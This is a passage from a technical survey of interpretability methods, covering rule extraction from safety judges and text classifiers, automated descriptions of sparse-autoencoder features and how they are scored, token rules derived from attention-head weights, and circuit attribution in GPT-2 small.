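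The graph soon becomes too large to read, so GloVE merges similar concepts in repeated rounds. Suppose other prompts have added "beheading a chicken" and "decapitating a statue" to the harmful group. GloVE puts these in a cluster with "cutting off heads", and a language model proposes several labels for the cluster, such as "decapitation" and "violence against people". A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label. All three concepts entail "decapitation" and none of them entails "violence against people", so "decapitation" replaces all three and takes over their arrows. "Distressing imagery" is not in the cluster and stays as it is. If "culinary context" similarly merges with "farm work" into "practical task", the graph gives this rule:

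harmful IF decapitation DESPITE practical task, genuine inquiry

Merging makes the rule general. Suppose the statue prompt included the clause "despite art project". "Decapitation" also inherits the arrow from that clause, so the rule now covers someone who beheads a fish for an art project, even though no prompt combined a fish with an art project. The judge may or may not respond that way.

Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the links between "because" and "despite" concepts. They also prove a lower bound on how well the original concepts support the final labels, but this bound weakens with every round. If each merge requires an entailment probability above t, the bound after N rounds contains the factor t^N. With t = 0.9 and five rounds, that factor is about 0.59.

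GloVE applies a finished "despite" rule only if the text contains the main concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts. This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, since "harmful despite the cooking" would normally imply that the request is also harmful without the cooking. A concept gets an unconditional rule only if it has no arrows.

Rules can also conflict. If the judge labels one prompt about fish heads harmful and a similar one harmless, the graph has arrows in both directions, and any prompt with both concepts matches two rules with opposite verdicts. The rules then show which considerations compete but not which one wins. A regression avoids this by giving every concept a weight. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart) fits such a regression to concepts that a language model finds, to explain why judges and people prefer one response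 to another.

### How closely the rules match two judges

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges that screen for harmful content, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, using seven public data sets and GELPE as the baseline. The table gives the fidelity of each set of rules in per cent.

| Data set | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
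|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, the concept rules did better on six data sets and tied on BeaverTails. For Llama Guard, the word rules did better on five, tied on BeaverTails and did worse only on SafeRLHF. The word rules averaged 80%, compared with 78% for GloVE.

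Some of GELPE's wins mean little. Gajcin and colleagues also report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores prompts that both the rules and the judge label harmless. For Llama Guard on XSTest, GELPE's F1 is only 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE. Nearly all of GELPE's 63% agreement with Llama Guard on XSTest must therefore come from harmless prompts, so it reveals almost nothing about what Llama Guard blocks. The pattern is similar on OpenAIMod, where F1 is 0.28 for GELPE and 0.67 for GloVE.

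Some of GloVE's highest fidelity scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are weak evidence that its rules capture context. Both benchmarks are collections of harmful requests, so the rule "everything is harmful" would match a competent judge almost every time. XSTest is a better test because it includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. GloVE's fidelity there is 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

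GloVE's results also vary between experiments. Its fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 83% in the main comparison and 74% in a second experiment, which tested the effect of removing FactReasoner. Without FactReasoner, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 99% to zero on SimpleSafetyTests and from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm. But it rose from 93% to 100% on HarmBench, and for Llama Guard it rose on both OpenAIMod and XSTest. Checking the labels evidently prevents some large drops in fidelity, but it doesn't always improve the rules.

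Rules are meant to let people predict the judge, and Gajcin and colleagues tested this with 18 of their coworkers. One group received GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's, and everyone predicted the judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and no group worked without rules, so the study can't establish whether either set helped. However, participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04). Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand the rules and that faithful rules may be harder to interpret.

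### Taking the variables from inside a classifier

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for concepts in the classifier's own activity instead of using another model to propose them. This requires access to the classifier's weights. They trained small language models on various text classification tasks, including six with two categories each: text message spam, tweet sentiment, film review sentiment, formality, toxicity and sarcasm.

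A language model's last step multiplies its final-layer activity by a matrix, U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same step to an earlier layer to see which words its activity favours, a technique known as the logit lens. It often fails in the earlier layers because, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains, their activity is not yet in the form that U expects. The J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for this. If h is the activity at one position in layer ℓ, the vocabulary scores are

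r = U · Norm(J_ℓ h)

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The matrix J_ℓ estimates how a small change in h would, on average, affect the final layer's activity at that position and later ones. Gao and colleagues calculated it from 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position in a message, in each of the later layers. It discards words that would give away the answer, such as "spam" or "toxic". Each remaining word becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is on if the word appeared anywhere in the readings for that message. J-Miner drops variables that are on in fewer than 3% of messages, which leaves 521 to 6,550 candidates, depending on the task.

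J-Miner then ranks each candidate v by the gap in its trigger rates:

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

Here π₁(v) is the share of messages with v on among those the classifier puts in category 1, and π₀(v) is the same share for category 0. Suppose "worse" is on in 60% of the reviews the classifier labels negative and 10% of those it labels positive. The gap Δ(v) is then 0.5. The rule "negative if 'worse' is on" matches the classifier on 60% of the negative reviews and 90% of the positive ones, an average of 75%. The best rule that uses only v matches the classifier at an average rate of 1/2 + Δ(v)/2 across the two categories, so ranking by Δ(v) puts the best single variables first.

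The last step combines the top K variables into a rule that imitates the classifier's outputs. One option is a Boolean rule with up to five conditions joined by AND and OR. The other is a linear scorecard, which adds up a weight for every variable that is on:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

Each c is 1 if its variable is on and 0 otherwise, b is a starting score, and the output is category 1 if z is above zero.

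One of the messages that Gao and colleagues examined is "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". It turned on "bad" and "worse" and, at the token "soooo", also "amazing". With five variables and invented weights, a scorecard for positive sentiment would work like this:

| Variable | Weight | State | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | +0.4 |
| amazing | +1.5 | on | +1.5 |
| happy | +1.2 | off | 0 |
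| bad | −2.1 | on | −2.1 |
| worse | −1.3 | on | −1.3 |
| dead | −0.9 | off | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.5 |

The total is below zero, so the output is "negative". Turning off "bad" would raise the score to 0.6 and change the output, while turning off "worse" would raise it only to −0.2. A Boolean rule such as "positive if 'amazing' is on and neither 'bad' nor 'worse' is" gives the same answer for this message.

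Unlike the Boolean rule, the scorecard can't make the effect of "amazing" depend on "bad" and "worse". Yet the scorecards had a mean fidelity of 88.8% over the six tasks, compared with 86.0% for the Boolean rules. The scorecards had the advantage of using 16 variables, while the Boolean rules used at most five of them, but simple addition clearly works well here. This is probably because the classifier has already taken much of the context into account by the time J-Miner reads its activity. For example, "bad" can produce different activity in "not bad" and "so bad". Much of the context sensitivity would then be in how the variables turn on, so the rule that combines them can be simple.

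### Fidelity against the number of variables

Gao and colleagues measured the scorecards' fidelity on 300 held-out messages for spam and 600 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | 1 variable | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 85.3% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
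| Film reviews | 76.0% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| Tweets | 69.8% | 75.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 63.7% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Mean | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 91.3% |

The first doubling of the number of variables adds more than four points on average, and the last two add between one and one and a half points each. A single variable is nearly enough for spam, while sarcasm is still improving at 64. Always guessing the more common output would match the sarcasm classifier 54.8% of the time, and 16 variables close only about 45% of the gap between that and a perfect match, compared with 97% for spam.

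Rules with 16 literal words, fitted in the same way, averaged 71.7%, 17 points below rules with internal variables. Rules with just one internal variable scored higher (80.4%) than rules with 32 words (74.6%), leaving out sarcasm, for which there were too few common words. Literal words did well only on spam, where 16 of them reached 92.3%. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four tasks with six classifiers from four model families, and the internal variables did better in all 24 cases.

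A faithful rule also has to copy the classifier's mistakes. Of the 281 mistakes across the six tasks, the scorecards reproduced 66.2% and the literal-word rules 50.9%. On inputs the classifier got right, the scorecards' fidelity works out to about 90%. The scorecards are therefore less reliable for predicting the classifier's mistakes than its correct answers, and the mistakes are often what an auditor most wants to find.

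The scorecards reproduce the classifier's mistakes mostly because of their variables, not their weights. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels, the scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes. If the classifier's activity misrepresents a message, any rule that uses that activity as input is likely to make the same mistake.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

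Gao and colleagues define K*(δ), the fewest variables needed for a given fidelity, as the smallest K for which some rule with K variables disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction δ of inputs. Checking every set of variables is infeasible, because even the smallest pool, which has 521 variables, contains about 10^30 possible sets of 16.

Finding K* is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for all problems whose solutions are quick to check. No such fast method is known. The proof shows that a method for finding the smallest rule would also solve set cover, a classic NP-hard problem in which the task is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element.

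For example, suppose there are six elements and three sets: A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, B = {1, 2, 5} and C = {3, 4, 6}. Each element has one input, and the classifier puts all six inputs in category 1. It puts a seventh input in category 0. Each set has a variable that is on for exactly the inputs for that set's elements, so no variable is on for the seventh input.

Any rule that matches the classifier perfectly must use at least one variable that is on for input 1. Otherwise, inputs 1 and 7 would have the same values for all the rule's variables and get the same output. The same is true of inputs 2 to 6, so the sets behind the rule's variables must cover all six elements. Conversely, if some sets cover all six, the rule "category 1 if any of these variables is on" is perfect. The smallest perfect rule therefore uses the variables for B and C, the smallest cover.

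J-Miner's ranking would miss this solution. A is on for four of the six inputs in category 1, so its gap is 0.67, while B and C have gaps of 0.5. The ranking puts A first, so J-Miner would use all three variables to get a perfect match. Variables that are best individually may overlap, and J-Miner does not check for that.

The ranking does well for very small rules. Gao and colleagues tried every pair of candidates, and the best pairs reached 82.1% on held-out messages, only one point more than J-Miner's top two. They also tried all rules with one or two variables and proved that 90% fidelity on the fitting data takes exactly one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The two variables for toxicity reach only 86% on held-out messages. Trying every combination isn't feasible for larger rules, so the 75% for sarcasm with 16 variables may reflect a poor choice of variables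 as well as a difficult task.

### What a variable named "worse" stands for

GloVE's concept "culinary context" has its ordinary meaning, so a reader can check whether a prompt has one, but the concept may have played no part in the judge's verdict. J-Miner derives its variable "worse" from the classifier's own activity, but the name may be misleading.

The variable is on if "worse" was among the three highest-scoring words at some position in one of the inspected layers. If it is off, that doesn't mean the message describes something better. On average, a variable's name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the times that the variable was on. Scorecards that ignored the cases where the name appeared had almost the same fidelity as before, at 88.6%, while those that used only these cases fell to 63.3%. The name can also contradict the message's meaning, as when "soooo" in a scathing review turned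 on "amazing".

The variables are useful even without readable names. Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure on four tasks with the plain logit lens, and only 24 of the 64 selected variables were complete English words. The others were mostly foreign-language tokens, along with fragments such as "erci" and "pekt". These scorecards had a mean fidelity of 90.8%, compared with 89.9% for the J-lens, where 63 of the 64 variables were English words. Scorecards built from sparse autoencoder features, which have no names, reached 91.7%.

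Another worry is that "worse" may be little more than a synonym for the classifier's negative label. J-Miner excludes the labels themselves but not words with similar meanings. If the classifier has already judged a review negative, its activity may well favour "worse", and the rule would then restate the verdict without giving a criterion for it.

A result from layer 14 of the 24 counts partly against this. For tweets, film reviews and toxicity, reading the verdict directly at the position where the classifier gives its answer matched the final output only 55% to 60% of the time, so the verdict was not yet readable there. Scorecards that used the message's own positions in the same layer already reached 83% to 89%. The variables are therefore not copies of a verdict already formed at the answer position, but the results would look the same if the classifier had formed a judgement at the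 words themselves.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the variables point to words that matter to the classifier. For each message, they took the variable that contributed most to the score, deleted the words it had been read from, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of words at random. The difference was statistically significant for every task and ranged from 7 to 21 percentage points. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" had been read from "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the classifier's output to non-toxic.

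This is modest evidence. The prediction failed in about four cases out of ten, and the test can't isolate the effect of any one variable because deleting words changes several at once. In the toxic comment, for example, the deletion turned off "hate" and three other variables.

Finally, Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict the 16 variables from the message alone, so that the scorecard could run without the classifier. The text model got all 16 right for only 18% of messages, but using its predictions raised the scorecard's fidelity from 88.8% to 91.1%. When the predicted variables changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's output 86% of the time. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the text model missed the "amazing" variable and turned on seven extra negative ones, which made the evidence for "negative" look much stronger than it was in the classifier's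 own activity. A rule can therefore match a classifier's decisions more often while describing the evidence behind them less accurately.

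## Stating what internal features respond to

J-Miner names its variables after words in the model's vocabulary, and those names can be misleading. A proper rule for a feature would let someone predict whether the feature will be active on a new text. "Active on the names of Canadian cities" is such a rule, although it predicts activity inside the model rather than the model's answer. Researchers get these rules by describing what the texts that activate a feature have in common, or by calculating from the model's weights which tokens activate it.

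### Writing a description from examples

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features for a single layer, far too many for people to study one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. It described about 300,000 neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward layers of a model called GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scaled the approach up to the features of sparse autoencoders. The usual procedure is:

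1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Take the texts with the strongest activation, cut a short passage around each peak, and mark the tokens on which the feature is active.
3. Give the passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, together with new passages, and have it predict where the feature is active.
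5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Scores differ in what the scorer has to predict. In *simulation*, it predicts a strength for every token. If a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and m and n are their averages over all tokens, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(a − m)(p − n) / √(Σ(a − m)² · Σ(p − n)²)

The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In *detection*, the scorer only judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the description. In *fuzzing*, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's success rates on active and inactive passages, so always answering "yes" gives 50%.

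### Why the strongest examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) had already described a problem with step 2. A neuron in BERT, an early transformer from Google, can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same is true of directions that combine several neurons. Features are also directions, so they may have this problem too.

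The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's internal activity and to the narrow range of sentences in any one data set. For example, if similar sentences produce similar activity, they form clusters. Some cluster will lie furthest along any given direction, so the top sentences for that direction may come mostly from that cluster and look uniform. Another data set would have different clusters and might suggest a different concept for the same direction. A uniform list of top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a single concept.

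Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They had another model list words and phrases that fitted each description, put these in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fitted, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

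A wrong description can get a high score because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. They used five with the strongest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Only a passage with "2001" in it would expose the mistake. The five strongest passages can't include one, because the neuron is inactive on that year, so it would have to be among the five random ones. If a share s of all passages contain "2001", the chance of that is

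1 − (1 − s)⁵

For s = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time even though half of what it covers is wrong. Among the 300 neurons, the original score was almost unrelated to the score on the stricter test (a correlation of −0.1).

Some descriptions are also ambiguous. One reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". A rule has to settle cases like the question mark, so many of these descriptions are hints that a person could use to write a rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be a better medium.

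Newer procedures choose their examples more carefully. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how active the feature is, with a separate bin for inactive ones. A language model sees passages from all the bins, writes a description of at most 20 words, and then predicts the bin of each of 50 documents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also draws examples from the whole range of activation, and adds harder inactive passages, on which a feature with a similar direction is active. These passages would lower the score of a description that is too broad, such as "sport" for a feature that is active only on tennis. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

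### What a high score is worth

Even with better examples, the way a program prepares the test passages can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for this in test data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. In its stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and active ones had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the description and the text. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, it answers "yes" for any passage with a different number. Over 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions. A version that infers the number from the marks alone reached 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

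The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. But if a rule can reach 0.969 without using the description, a score of 0.84 doesn't show that the description is good.

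A fairer test compares the real description with a shuffled one. Chen did this for 49 features, using passages cut at random points so that the scorer could not predict the peak from its position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the real description and at 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but not much, since a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in activation.

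### Testing descriptions on near misses

Several systems from 2026 treat a description as a hypothesis and have a language model look for cases that would refute it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, present an agent called DAFI. It writes prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and others that are close in meaning but should not. If A is the share of the first group that activate the feature and B is the share of the near misses that leave it inactive, the input score is

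S = 2AB / (A + B)

Suppose a feature is active on anything about tennis and the description is "Wimbledon". Every prompt about Wimbledon activates the feature, so A = 1. But prompts about other tournaments also activate it, so B might be only 0.2, which would make the score 0.33. The description "sport" has the opposite problem, because many prompts that fit it don't activate the feature.

DAFI revises a description up to ten times. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the input score rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. An earlier agent, SAGE, reached 78.3%. Since DAFI uses this score as feedback, some of the gain may come from fitting descriptions to the score.

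The agent can also work without a large collection of text by putting every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and recording which ones activate the feature. For a single feature, this takes 87% less processing than searching a corpus, and it sometimes found activating tokens missing from the available examples. The final score was slightly lower, at 88.5%. Templates this short can't reveal a feature that depends on something several sentences back, unless the agent adds the right context.

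Liu and colleagues also increased each feature's activity to see how the model's output changed. For 215 features, they had good descriptions of both the texts that activate the feature and the words that it promotes. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of these features. One feature is active on mentions of tourism and promotes destination names, such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A correct description of what activates a feature can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

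*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar loop. An agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, and revises them up to four times. One feature was originally described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", and the revised versions added that the text had to be in informal French. For another feature, the agent could not tell whether code and equations or medical terms was the better description, so it reported both.

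They report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original description was ranked against up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude therefore did about as well as chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first nearly twice as often as chance would predict. The French example is a clear improvement, but the overall comparison doesn't establish that revision usually helps.

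### Describing groups of features

A single answer may involve hundreds of features, so some systems describe them in groups. These systems start from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer and how they affected each other.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that ordinary example passages are misleading because they highlight the token on which a neuron is active, when the cause may be much earlier in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore calculates how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. It groups neurons with similar profiles and has a language model describe each group.

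ADAG, which describes groups of neurons automatically, was tested on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the model answers by first retrieving Texas and then Austin. For eight groups of neurons, ADAG's descriptions of the inputs had a mean correlation of 0.774 with the real values, compared with 0.779 for descriptions by people. For effects on the output, the figures were 0.812 for ADAG and 0.648 for people. ADAG had an advantage, since it generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. It also did worse than people on some groups, such as the one that promotes the answer "Austin", where its input description scored 0.437 and the human one 0.665.

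A much simpler method gives good results on the same kind of question. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe each feature from five examples and the words it promotes or suppresses, then have GPT-5 mini sort the descriptions into groups. They tested the groups by giving a language model ten passages and asking it to pick the five that activate a feature in the group. The model was right about 82% of the time for both human-made groups and automatic groups of similar size, and 55% of the time for random groups. In 97 of 100 two-step questions, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had found.

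None of these studies can check a description against the right answer, because nobody knows what the features of a trained language model stand for. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small transformers whose internal steps follow known programs. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by changing the component's activity. It then assigns the component one of five labels. The best language model tested chose the right label for 79% of the 163 components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Written descriptions were less accurate, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partly correct and 1 means correct.

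The stronger models usually started from a reasonable hypothesis. Most failures came later, when a model planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled the question. The hard part is finding out whether a plausible description is true, and better writing would not fix that.

### Calculating token rules from the weights

Friedman and colleagues avoid descriptions in words where they can and derive rules about tokens from an attention head's weights. They calculate one score for how much the head attends to a token and another for what that token contributes to the output.

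Let q be a feature that is active on the current token and k a feature that is active on that token or an earlier one. These are called the query feature and the key feature. The *attention score*, attn(q, k), measures how strongly q directs the head towards tokens with k. The *value score*, value(k), measures how much k raises or lowers the output feature that the rule is about. Both come from multiplying the features' directions by the head's weights:

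attn(q, k) = d_q · (W_Qᵀ W_K d_k)

value(k) = u · (W_V d_k)

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two input features, and u is the direction for reading the output feature. W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices. These formulas don't use any text, so the scores can reveal token combinations that appear in none of the examples.

To see how the scores combine, suppose that each token has a single feature with a strength of 1. If token i has attention score sᵢ and value score vᵢ, the head gives it the weight

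wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and the input to the output feature is the weighted sum z = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. The feature is active if z is above zero and silent otherwise. Real tokens have several features with different strengths, so sᵢ and vᵢ are themselves sums.

A key feature with a high attention score and a positive value score gives a *skip-gram rule*. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small follows the rule

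[If] … [then] → active

In a skip-gram rule, the dots stand for any tokens in between. One feature is active on "then" in "If you want to take the risk, then". Other features need a list of such rules and are active if any of them applies. One list pairs words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with later words such as "cruise" and "seat". A skip-gram rule is a conjunction, so it captures a simple form of context sensitivity.

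### How a distractor silences a feature

A key feature can also have a high attention score and a negative value score. Friedman and colleagues call such a feature a distractor. It gives an *absence rule*, under which the output feature is active only if the distractor is absent.

Suppose a text contains one key token with an attention score of 2 and a value of +1, and eight neutral tokens with scores and values of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the key token's attention weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 8), or about 0.48. Now suppose the text also contains a distractor with an attention score of 3 and a value of −0.5.

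| Token | Attention score | Value score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | +1 | 0.480 | 0.208 |
| Eight neutral tokens (total weight) | 0 each | 0 each | 0.520 | 0.226 |
| Distractor | 3 | −0.5 | not present | 0.566 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.48 | −0.07 |

The distractor affects the feature in two ways. It reduces the key's weight from 0.480 to 0.208, because the weights must add up to one. It also contributes −0.283, which lowers the sum from 0.208 to about −0.07, so the feature does not activate. If the distractor's value were 0, it would only weaken the feature, from 0.48 to 0.21.

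With the same numbers, the feature follows a *counting rule* if tokens can occur more than once. Two keys and one distractor give a sum of about 0.11, so the feature is active again. A second distractor turns it off, and a third key turns it back on. The feature is active when there are at least 1.36 times as many keys as distractors, a condition that no rule about the mere presence of a token can express. In GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times, but they found only a few features of this kind.

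One example of an absence rule is a feature that is active on "com" when "://" came earlier, as in a web address, but inactive if the address contains the distractor "twitter". Someone who looked at the texts that activate this feature would see web addresses and describe the feature as "the end of a web address". They would not see the effect of "twitter", because the texts in which it keeps the feature inactive would not be among them.

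The reader would not notice the gap either. If 5% of web addresses contained "twitter", a random list of 20 would have none about 36% of the time. Adding random inactive texts hardly helps, since very few of them would be web addresses. Harder negatives are more likely to reveal the exception, because another feature for web addresses may well be active on those containing "twitter". An agent that writes near misses could also find the exception, but it would have to think of trying "twitter". In the weights, "twitter" stands out because, as a key, it has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) and a slightly negative value.

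### How well token rules fit GPT-2 small

To extract rules from the whole model, Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head and sampled 100 features from each. The dictionary for the inputs has 24,576 features, giving about 604 million possible key-query pairs. For each output feature, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their scores alone or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small sample of text. Ranking by effect covered more of the active texts with fewer rules but produced more false alarms.

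They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. The fit was worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules. A list of 100 rules is long but may still be easy to understand. The rules about vehicles, for example, don't interact, so a reader can take them in as a group. But if the reader then shortens the list to "words related to driving", it becomes as vague as an ordinary description.

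The test was also rather easy. It used the texts that activated each feature most strongly and an equal number of random inactive texts. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts seldom resemble the active ones, so the test would miss many false positives. For example, a skip-gram rule for web addresses would wrongly predict activity on every Twitter link, but hardly any Twitter links would appear in the test. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the scoring of GPT-4's descriptions.

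The paper gives different figures for how common absence rules are. The abstract gives over a quarter of features in the first layer, and the introduction gives over a third. The results section reports a distractor for the majority of features with skip-gram rules, without restricting this to one layer. These can all be true, because the appendix shows the share rising with depth. The safest reading is that at least a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor, and that the share is higher in later layers. All these figures are rough, since they come from checking only the highest-scoring key-query pair for each feature. They also count distractors in the weights, whether or not the distractors matter in real text.

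Between 5% and 25% of the real texts that matched a feature's skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active on these on average. To test whether the distractor caused this, Friedman and colleagues took texts that matched the rule for a first-layer feature and added the distractor word to the beginning one to four times. Average activation fell further with each copy. This is better evidence than the comparison of existing texts, which might differ in other ways, but it covers only the first layer.

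The first layer is also where token rules are easiest to write, because each input there corresponds to a particular token. In later layers, the keys and queries are features that earlier layers computed. A rule then takes the form "feature 812 … feature 77 → active", and someone has to state what those two features respond to. One option is to replace each feature with its own rules, but the list grows with every layer, and rules about attention heads leave out the feed-forward layers in between. The other is to describe the two features from examples, but the rule will then lack any exception that the descriptions leave out.

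## Checking whether one mechanism handles all inputs

A correct description of a feature doesn't establish that the model uses that feature on every input. A model may answer a whole class of questions correctly while using one mechanism for some and another for the rest. A rule based on only one mechanism will then fail on some inputs, most likely the unusual ones.

The standard example is *indirect object identification*, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct answer is the name that has occurred only once, in this case "Mary". *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found that GPT-2 small gets about 99% of simple sentences like this one right. But it could do so in several ways. For example, it might suppress any name that occurs twice, or pick out a name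 by its position. Both methods would give "Mary" here, but they could give different names in a longer sentence.

### What an average can hide

Most methods for finding a circuit treat the model as a set of components joined by connections. For each prompt xᵢ, they estimate how much each connection e contributes to the answer. This estimate is the connection's *attribution score*, s(e, xᵢ). They then average the scores over all n prompts in the data set and keep the connections with the highest averages:

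s(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(e, xᵢ)

Suppose half of the prompts use one mechanism and half use another:

| Connection | Score on first half | Score on second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three connections have the same average, so the method keeps them all and returns a single circuit. That circuit doesn't show that P and Q never work together. The method may also miss a mechanism for rare inputs, since a connection that scores 0.8 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages only 0.04.

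Researchers then check the circuit's faithfulness, usually with this formula:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

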